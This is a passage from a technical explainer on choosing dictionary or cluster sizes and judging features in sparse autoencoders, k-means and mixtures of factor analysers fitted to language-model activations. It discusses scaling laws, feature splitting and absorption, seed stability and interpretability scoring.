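Even when every doubling of the number of components lowers the error equally, each added component helps less than the one before. At Gemma's layer 6, growing the MFA from 1,000 to 8,000 regions lowers the error by 0.029 per thousand regions added, while growing it from 8,000 to 32,000 lowers it by only 0.004 per thousand. A plot of error against the number of components therefore always seems to level off on linear axes, but logarithmic axes show whether the returns per doubling are shrinking.

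### Why each doubling helps so little

Suppose the activations evenly fill a shape with $m$ dimensions, and $K$ centroids divide it into cells of equal volume. Each cell's volume is proportional to $1/K$, so its width is proportional to $K^{-1/m}$. The average squared distance to the centroid is then proportional to

$$K^{-2/m}.$$

This is the standard rate for *quantisation*, the approximation of continuous data by a fixed list of points. The circle in the earlier section has $m = 1$, so doubling the centroids cut its error to about a quarter. Doubling them halves the error in two dimensions, but reduces it by only 6.7% in 20 dimensions.

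At Gemma's layer 6, k-means error falls about as fast as it would for data spread evenly over a shape with 20 to 22 dimensions. At layer 18, the corresponding shape has 27 to 29 dimensions. Real activations don't fill one shape evenly, so these figures don't measure their true dimension, but they explain why an improvement of a few percent per doubling of the number of centroids is normal. At 6.6% per doubling, halving the error at layer 6 would take about ten more doublings, or over 30 million centroids.

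Local directions can improve the rate. If each region has enough of them to cover all $m$ dimensions of the shape, only the shape's curvature causes error, and the squared error falls as $K^{-4/m}$. On the same circle, going from four to eight regions with one direction each cut the unexplained variance from 0.8% to 0.05%, a factor of 16. With full coverage, the MFAs' errors should fall almost twice as fast per doubling of $K$ as those of k-means. They fall more slowly than that, which suggests that ten loadings miss much of the variation inside each region. If so, raising the rank might help more than adding regions.

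The quantisation formula predicts the same proportional fall at every doubling, so it can't explain a fall that shrinks. That requires some error that more components don't remove:

$$E(K) = A K^{-b} + e.$$

Suppose the error starts at 2, made up of a constant $e = 1$ and a remainder that halves each time the number of components doubles. The first three doublings reduce the error to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, which are drops of 25%, 17% and 10%.

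Fitting this formula to the MFA errors gives a constant of about 4.28 at Gemma's layer 18, only 4% below the error with 32,000 regions. At layer 6 the constant is about 0.49, far below the current error of 0.800. Adding regions would therefore barely reduce the error at layer 18 but could reduce it substantially at layer 6. These estimates are rough at best, because a formula with three unknowns can fit any three such errors exactly. Training an MFA of a fourth size would test the formula.

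### Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

Gao and colleagues fitted a similar formula to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations, with $n$ latents and $k$ of them active. The fraction of variance left unexplained was

$$L(n, k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the error that a larger dictionary doesn't remove. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes roughly

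$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199.$$

Doubling the number of latents in an SAE from 32,768 to 65,536 cuts the unexplained variance by 6.2%. If the formula still holds at a million latents, doubling from there would cut it by 4.7%. Extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. With $k = 128$, doubling from 32,768 latents cuts the unexplained variance by 7.8%.

Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect a constant term, but including it made the formula fit substantially better. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which sparse atoms can hardly compress. The constant describes how SAEs behave at sizes that people can train, and isn't an absolute limit. As they point out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything by having an atom in every direction, though it would reveal no structure.

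The right dictionary size also depends on the language model, so a size that works for GPT-2 is a poor guide for a much larger model. With $k$ fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, each with twice as many latents as the one before. Replacing every activation with the mean activation makes the model's predictions worse. In the table, "loss recovered" is the share of the lost prediction quality that is restored by using the SAE's reconstruction instead of the mean.

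| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous size | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% | 0.958 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 0.963 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% | 0.970 |

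The returns clearly diminish as the dictionary grows. L0 can't be responsible, because it hardly changes from 3,072 latents onwards, but undertraining may explain some of the effect. All eight SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, although by the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2, the largest needs about 18 times as many tokens to converge as the smallest.

### Error that extra latents leave behind

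Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what SAEs fail to reconstruct. They computed the error vectors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where an error vector is the activation minus its reconstruction. Then they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. An error that a linear map can predict may come from features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. For example, if an SAE ignores a direction, its error is the activation's component along that direction. The predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew.

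The rest, which Engels and colleagues call *nonlinear error*, stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activations' variance as the SAEs grew with L0 held fixed, in the middle layers of both Gemma models. It fell when more latents were active. The largest SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a large SAE's error well.

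New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear error, and their latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned sparse features than the linear error. The amortisation gap is not the main cause of the nonlinear error, since choosing the coefficients by optimisation at inference reduced it only very slightly. When Engels and colleagues tested the two parts of the error separately in the language model, both worsened its predictions, each roughly in proportion to its size.

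If the same tokens stay badly reconstructed as a dictionary grows, adding more latents is unlikely to help. Allowing more latents to be active on each token is a better first step.

### Continuous features can absorb latents

The number of latents doesn't determine how many features an SAE represents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as a budget of $N$ latents to divide among features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

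$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, neither of which is strictly true in practice.

A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, the best SAE with $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most common features. When the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more latents can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

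A continuous feature, such as a position on a circle, can keep absorbing latents as they tile it more finely. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features represented grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, multiplying the number of latents by 1,000 multiplies the number of features they represent by only about 126. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents represented 3 million features.

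To test whether this could happen, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic shapes. On the surfaces of spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as they would if a feature could be present at different strengths, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and the strongest argument against the pessimistic scenario.

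Real SAEs don't seem to use so few atoms, since Bhalla and colleagues found many for each shape in Llama's activations. That shows some tiling, but not that tiling takes up most of a large dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs are active. When they ranked the latents by frequency, it fell as a power law of rank with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured exponents would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. The measurement therefore doesn't give a usable estimate, and they leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

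### Narrower regions and split latents

In an MFA, adding regions makes each one more specific. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of regions as broad or narrow, based on 25 text contexts that fit each region well. A broad region covers a theme such as film genres, and a narrow one covers a specific pattern such as the word "National". Three human annotators and the language model agreed on all 29 test regions, so the labels are fairly trustworthy.

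Using more regions increased the share of narrow ones in both models, but by different amounts. In Gemma the balance shifted towards narrow regions, while in Llama most regions were still broad even with 32,000 of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, perhaps because the models' architectures differ. The same number of regions can therefore give very different levels of detail in two models.

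With more regions, the loadings, which describe variation within each region, also captured differences in meaning more often and differences in form, such as capitalization or punctuation, less often. This finding is less certain because the human annotators often disagreed about the loadings, with an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

In SAEs, the corresponding effect is *feature splitting*, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, with one active on letters and another on digits.

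Splitting can occur even if the existing latents already span the feature's subspace. Suppose a two-dimensional feature has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). Representing the point (1, 1) takes a coefficient of 1 on each, for an L1 penalty of 2. Adding an atom of length 1 along the diagonal lowers the penalty to about 1.41, because the point then needs only that atom. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that, for features whose values fill a sphere, adding any other direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss if the L1 penalty isn't too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

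A limit on the number of active latents can also cause splitting. Suppose a feature has $d$ dimensions, but the SAE can use at most $k$ atoms at a time to represent it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To reconstruct every value of the feature to within a small distance $\varepsilon$, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of atoms must grow at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

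For a 16-dimensional feature with eight active atoms, the exponent is 1, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles this lower bound. With four active atoms, the exponent is 3, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by eight. With 16 active atoms, a fixed set of 16 atoms can reconstruct the feature perfectly if the coefficients can be negative.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with known feature subspaces. For each feature, they counted the atoms responsible for 90% of the SAE's contribution to that feature's subspace, measured by squared length. With 64 active latents, the SAE used an average of 31.8 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active latents, it used 646.8, and reconstruction was worse. For a four-dimensional feature, it used about eight atoms in both cases.

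The counts of 31.8 and eight are close to two atoms per dimension, where the loss levelled off in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues. This agreement suggests that SAEs can find a compact solution if enough latents can be active. If a concept is split into many latents, a larger L0 is therefore worth trying before a different dictionary size.

### No dictionary size gives canonical units

If some dictionary size recovered the network's true features, it would be the obvious choice. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested SAEs for completeness and atomicity.

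*Stitching* tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents that information, so the stitched SAE counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity serves as a shortcut. It is 1 for two atoms that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counted as new if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE.

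By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of these latents is active on the phrase "make sure" and has no close match in the smaller SAE. When it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE is therefore missing some information, not just representing the same information more coarsely.

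Using a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because its latents may be combinations of simpler parts. To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and represented each of 49,152 atoms as a sum of about four parts. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model chose the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

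The evidence that larger SAEs contain combinations is good but incomplete. Leask and colleagues show that the parts their meta-SAE found resemble latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the parts with those latents and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so its parts leave out much of what distinguishes one atom from another. The results also don't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

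It is also doubtful that the dictionary is unique. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of atoms can tile the same curved shape equally well, so two training runs could produce different dictionaries even if both represent the shape accurately.

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. There is no equivalent test for MFAs, but their broad themes divide into ever narrower regions, which doesn't suggest a natural number of components either.

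### When to stop adding components

Since no size is correct for every purpose, the decision has to combine several measurements. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. **Measure held-out error at each doubling.** Fit at least four sizes, each twice as large as the last, with the same L0 or rank and enough training for each to converge. Calculate the proportional fall at each doubling and compare it with the differences between repeated runs at one size. A fall no larger than those differences is a reason to stop. If the fall is shrinking, check whether the same tokens remain badly reconstructed, since a larger L0 or rank may help them more.

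2. **Compare description lengths at equal error.** A wider SAE needs more bits to name each active latent but may need fewer active latents. According to the formula from Gao and colleagues, 32,768 latents with 64 active leave about as much variance unexplained as 65,536 latents with 40 active. At 7 bits per coefficient, each activation takes $64 \times (7 + 15) = 1{,}408$ bits with the smaller SAE and $40 \times (7 + 16) = 920$ bits with the larger one. The doubling is worthwhile here if the dataset is large enough to spread out the cost of storing the extra atoms. Once a doubling no longer shortens the total description, stop.

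3. **Look for duplicate and nearly empty components.** Count dead latents, tiny clusters and MFA regions with very low probability, then look for pairs of components that are almost identical. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, the neighbour was dead in every case. For MFAs, compare the centroids and the subspaces that the loadings span, not the individual loadings. If merging or removing such components leaves the held-out error almost unchanged, the model is larger than it needs to be.

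4. **Test each size on the intended task.** Choose the smallest model whose performance is about as good as the best. This test should take priority over the others when they disagree, because a small gain in reconstruction may make no difference to the task, or may come from exactly the information the task needs.

For the MFAs at Gemma's layer 18, growing from 8,000 to 32,000 regions adds 264,000 vectors but reduces the error by only 2.2% per doubling. Shafran and colleagues also found that it didn't consistently improve steering (changing activations to influence the model's output). For steering at that layer, 8,000 regions or even 1,000 would be a sensible choice. At layer 6, the error is still falling by 5.5% per doubling, so 64,000 regions are worth trying if the main goal is accurate reconstruction.

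## Deciding what counts as a feature

After fitting a model of the right size, we still have to decide which of its parts count as features. The parts are directions in an SAE, positions in k-means, and regions that each have a subspace in an MFA. Before labelling a part "Korean text" or "film genres", we need to know what it means for the part to be present, and whether it can be present to different degrees.

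### Present, absent and more

| Unit | Present when | Absent when | "More of it" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with a strength (SAE latent) | The latent's value is above zero | The value is zero | A larger value |
| Position (k-means centroid) | This centroid is the nearest | Another centroid is nearer | Nothing, though distance shows how typical the activation is |
| Region with a subspace (MFA) | The region has most of the responsibility | Another region has most of it | Nothing for the region as a whole, though coordinates give a position inside it |

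The last column matters when activations vary in length. If the point (4, 2) from the earlier example doubles to (8, 4), both of its dictionary coefficients also double, from 2.5 to 5. K-means and the MFA still describe it as (4, 2), as they did with the more distant point (20, 10).

Training does not guarantee that a latent's value measures the intensity of a property. A larger value could mean that the property is stronger, that the text contains more evidence for it, or that a slightly different case of it applies.

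People usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which its value is highest. Similarly, they can label a k-means cluster or an MFA region by reading the contexts that fit it best. For each loading, Shafran and colleagues took the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest, and labelled the two ends separately because the sign of a loading is arbitrary.

All these procedures describe the clearest cases. A label based on a latent's highest values may not fit its weaker ones. Clustering has a similar problem, because an outlying activation may belong to a region only because every other region fits even worse, and a label based on the region's core may not describe it. Sampling examples from the whole range is safer, as is including some where the latent is inactive or the activation falls outside the region.

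### Film genres and "National"

Shafran and colleagues use the broad film-genre region and the narrow "National" region mentioned earlier, both from Llama-3.1-8B, to illustrate what centroids and loadings capture. The table lists some of the next tokens that become more likely when an activation moves towards the centroid or along a loading.

| Part | Film-genre region | "National" region |
|---|---|---|
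| Centroid | thriller, horror, sitcom, romance | Association, Institute, Museum, Championship |
| Loading 1 | fantasy, tale, RPG, realms | Register, Historic |
| Loading 2 | sitcom, television, series | League, Football, Hockey |
| Loading 3 | detective, espionage, spy | Commission, Committee, Congress |

In the film region, the centroid captures the general theme and the loadings capture differences within it. In the "National" region, nearly all the inputs contain the same word, so the loadings can only reflect whether its context is heritage registers, sports leagues or political bodies. K-means would give all of these contexts the same description.

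The "National" region also has two reasonable labels. Its inputs suggest that it stands for the word "National", while its effect on the output suggests something like "the rest of an organisation's name is coming". A list of labels should record whether each one is based on inputs or on the effect on the output.

A narrow region in Gemma-2-2B, centred on the word "developing", shows the same pattern. Its loadings separate developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. Shafran and colleagues present these selected examples as qualitative evidence, and warn that a single loading may not line up with the main direction of variation in its region.

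### Loadings can rotate

That warning follows from the fact, mentioned earlier, that rotating the loadings leaves a region's covariance unchanged. For any rotation $Q$ of the coordinates,

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top + \Psi = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top + \Psi = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi = C_k,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The likelihood depends on the loadings only through $C_k$, so no amount of data can favour one version over another.

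For example, suppose a region has loadings (2, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns them into about (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The new loadings have different lengths and directions and aren't perpendicular, but they describe the same cloud of points. In the film region, the same rotation could turn the fantasy and television loadings into one that points towards both and another that runs from fantasy to television. We would then give them different names, though the model hadn't changed. In a region of rank 10, the coordinates can be rotated through 45 independent angles.

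The subspace is therefore the unit to interpret. Positions inside it are also meaningful, as long as we compare whole positions. The rotation changes an activation's coordinates from $\hat{z}_k$ to $Q^\top \hat{z}_k$ but preserves the distance between any two activations. The fitted model thus determines whether two contexts are close together within the region, but whether a context is high on loading 2 depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

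One can remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by using the principal axes of $W_k W_k^\top$ in order of variance. If the variances differ, this gives the same axes every time, which makes it easier to compare two fits. The convention doesn't make the axes meaningful, because there is no particular reason to expect a concept to lie along the direction of greatest variance.

### Latents that change with the seed

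SAEs don't have this exact freedom, because rotating their atoms would generally make the codes less sparse. But the atoms still depend on the random seed that sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

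Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. The explanation for one of them, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether it picks out the inputs that activate the latent. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a single training run evidently misses some interpretable latents.

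Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 layer. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half were stable and a tenth were unstable.

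This is much better than 42%, but the criterion was looser because it compared only the atoms, and the model, layer and dictionary size also differed. Chance can't explain the matches, because among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given atom would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, far below the 0.7 threshold.

Stability depends heavily on the activation rule. These results are for SAEs of the same width on the same GPT-2 layer.

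| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The SAE with the worst reconstruction is the most reproducible. Raising $k$ in the TopK SAEs from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at larger $k$. The previous section's advice to try a larger L0 when a concept splits into many latents can therefore make the latents less reproducible. Longer training lowered the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

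Losing the unstable latents would do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. The unstable latents also tend to track surface details. Substrings are mentioned in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

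Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some latents fail to reappear because they divide up a shared subspace differently in each run, much as an MFA's loadings can rotate. They built synthetic data to show that this can happen, placing 20 of 100 features in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

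The evidence is weaker in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms fit the unstable atoms of other runs well, but these subspaces had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures around 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so considerable overlap is expected by chance.

Seed tests can also reveal problems that don't show up in explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. A latent with a convincing name is therefore suspect if it appears in only one run. Appearing in every run is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent.

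### Would clusters be more stable?

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for k-means or MFAs on language model activations. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of initialising an MFA, but they measured distances between centroids within a single fitted model, and those distances don't show whether two runs produce the same regions.

In the closest result, which comes from brain recordings, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found that clusters of brain activity carried over between scanning sessions, and between people, better than individual recording sites did (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*). But clusters can carry over simply because researchers apply the old cluster labels to the new recordings, so we can't infer much from this about whether a second fit would find the same clusters.

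K-means can produce different clusters on different runs. It can stop at a poor solution, as the four-point example showed, and there can also be many equally good solutions. If the data points are spread evenly around a circle, eight evenly spaced centroids fit just as well after any rotation. If a second run shifts every boundary by half an arc, two random points that shared a cluster in the first run have only a 50% chance of sharing one in the second.

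Refitting with different random seeds is an especially useful test for clustering. Good fits should group the activations in much the same way every time if the activations form separate clumps, but the boundaries are likely to move if k-means is dividing a smooth cloud. To measure the agreement, one can take pairs of held-out activations that share a cluster in one run and count how many also share one in another. For an MFA, one should also match the regions between runs and compare the subspaces spanned by their loadings, since the individual loadings can differ even when the subspaces agree.

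### Scoring whether the parts make sense

Shafran and colleagues compared how interpretable MFA and SAE decompositions are, using 50 activations for each method. They wrote each reconstruction as a sum of vectors $v_i$, decided which of them were interpretable in context, and calculated the *interpretability fraction*

$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert},$$

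where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of interpretable parts. MFAs averaged 0.96 and SAEs 0.29.

Counting every latent equally, instead of weighting by length, would give the SAEs a similar score, because an average of 25% of their active latents were interpretable in context. But the comparison treats the methods differently in several other ways.

An MFA decomposition has two parts, the centroid and the whole local offset, while an SAE decomposition has dozens, each of which needs a description that fits. The annotators judged an offset with ten coordinates as one part. This is right because the loadings can be rotated, but nobody judged groups of SAE latents together.

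For the local offset, graduate students compared the activation with its 10 nearest neighbours in the region's coordinates and with the 10 farthest points. They called the offset interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the distant points. For SAE latents, a language model judged whether a published description was relevant to the token. Those descriptions come from the inputs that activate each latent most strongly, so they may not suit a weak activation. The language model agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample of 100 (Cohen's kappa of 0.61), which suggests that it applied the SAE test competently, but not that the two tests were equally hard.

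An SAE's constant offset $b$ isn't one of the parts in the sum, but an MFA centroid includes the mean of all the activations. Suppose this mean has length 10, a centroid differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 3, and the local offset has length 2. If only the centroid is interpretable, the score is $10.4/12.4 = 0.84$. Subtracting the mean first would lower it to $3/5 = 0.60$.

This last problem probably inflates the MFA score only slightly. With the lengths above, an MFA whose centroids are always interpretable and whose offsets are interpretable three quarters of the time would score 0.96, or 0.90 without the mean. Giving the SAE equal credit for its constant offset could matter more. If that offset had length 10 and the lengths of the latents' contributions added up to 30, the SAE's score would rise from 0.29 to 0.47, which is still far below the MFA's.

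A more basic objection is that vague labels can score well. A model with one centroid, labelled "text", would score 1 on every activation while revealing nothing. The 8,000 regions in the MFAs that Shafran and colleagues tested are far more specific, but the score doesn't measure specificity. It also leaves out the part of the activation that the model fails to reconstruct.

The experiment suggests that an MFA's label for an activation usually makes sense, while many of an SAE's active latents have descriptions that don't obviously fit the context. This is inconvenient for anyone reading SAE codes, but the ratio of 0.96 to 0.29 doesn't show that MFAs are three times as interpretable. A fairer test would subtract the mean from the centroids and use the same judging procedure for both methods. For instance, the judge could look at the activations whose whole SAE codes are most similar to that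 of a given activation and identify what they have in common. The test should also include mismatched labels, to measure how often the judge accepts a wrong description.

### An earlier comparison on images

In 2023, Klindt and colleagues found that k-means clusters scored higher than an SAE on a measure of interpretability. They used a ResNet50 image classifier trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each direction in an early layer's activation space, they took the five images whose activations lay farthest along it and measured how similar those images looked to one another. Directions from k-means scored −0.0159 on average, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary.

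They had some evidence that the index agrees with human judgement. When people guessed which of two images would strongly activate a neuron, the same similarity measure predicted their choices moderately well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance). But the test scored each centroid as a direction, so the five images were not necessarily the most typical members of its cluster.

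The index may also suit clusters better than dictionary atoms. An atom is supposed to represent one property among several, and five images that share only a curved edge can look very different overall. K-means groups activations by their overall similarity, so images in the same cluster are more likely to look alike. Colour seems to have helped the clusters too, since their largest advantage over individual neurons was on a test of colour similarity.

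Clusters were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained network, so part of their advantage comes from the images and the architecture. The SAE was also an early design with an L1 penalty, trained on 50,000 activations. The result is a reason to take clusters seriously, but it provides little evidence about current SAEs on language models.

### Labels that miss cases

A latent's label can fit every example someone looks at even though the latent is inactive on other inputs the label describes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent seems to stand for "starts with S" and is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its atom includes some of the "starts with S" direction. They call this *absorption*, because the specific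 latent has absorbed part of the general one.

The specific atom points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the specific latent's value on "short" is about five times as high as the general latent's, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting the specific latent to zero made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, the latent no longer had much effect on the answer.

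Sparsity encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE four perpendicular features of length 1. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. We can work out what the SAE gains by absorbing the general feature:

| Solution | General latent active | Specific latent active | Average L0 | Average L1 |
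|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 25% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct the inputs perfectly with the same number of latents. The L1 penalty falls less than L0 because the combined atom needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ to represent both features at full strength. The trained SAE learned the absorbing solution, but it recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

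Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a dominant effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes partial absorption, in which the general latent stays active but its value drops. The latent's value is then misleading too, because it can be lower for "short" than for "snake" even though both words start with S.

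Hard cluster assignment inherently has an equivalent fault. If one centroid covers words starting with S and another covers "short", the word "short" can belong only to the second. With the frequencies in the toy experiment, a "general" cluster without these cases would cover 80% of the inputs its label describes, the same as the absorbed latent. An MFA's soft responsibilities hardly help, since one region usually has nearly all the responsibility. The model can avoid this loss only by keeping "short" inside the larger region and representing it as a local offset, which becomes less likely as more regions are added.

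Clustering can also lose one of two unrelated features when they occur together, but the SAE in the toy experiment still represented the independent features correctly.

The fault is easier to anticipate in a clustering, though, because each activation gets only one cluster. Nobody should conclude from the label "short" that the word doesn't start with S. An SAE can have both latents active at once, so a reader will naturally take a zero as evidence that the feature is absent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates and percentages once other latents cover them. Anyone using that latent to detect numbers would miss those cases without warning.

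The top examples can't show which cases a part misses, because they include only inputs that activate it. To find the missed cases, one has to collect inputs that the label should cover, using a word list or a separately trained classifier, and count how many activate the part. Chanin and colleagues did this for all 26 letters. No SAE matched a simple linear classifier trained on the same activations. Latents in the sparser SAEs tended to be usually right when active but miss many cases, while those in the denser SAEs missed fewer but had more false alarms.

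### Themes that span several regions

If a broad concept is spread over several regions, researchers can label the group. Shafran and colleagues link each MFA region to the regions with the nearest centroids, then explore outwards from a chosen region. One such neighbourhood covers emotions, with separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings.

Of the regions tested, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, 36% with at least two and 20% with all three. These percentages add up to an average of 1.17 matching neighbours per region, or 39% of all neighbours. If each neighbour had matched independently with that probability, 77% of regions would have had at least one match and only 6% would have had three. The matches are therefore concentrated in some regions, which sit inside a consistent theme, while 39% of regions have no related neighbour among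 their nearest three.

Shafran and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen regions pass the same test, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is. The language model that judged the themes was told to be conservative, but also to accept themes that were "clearly related, even if a bit different". With broad regions, some matches would occur by chance.

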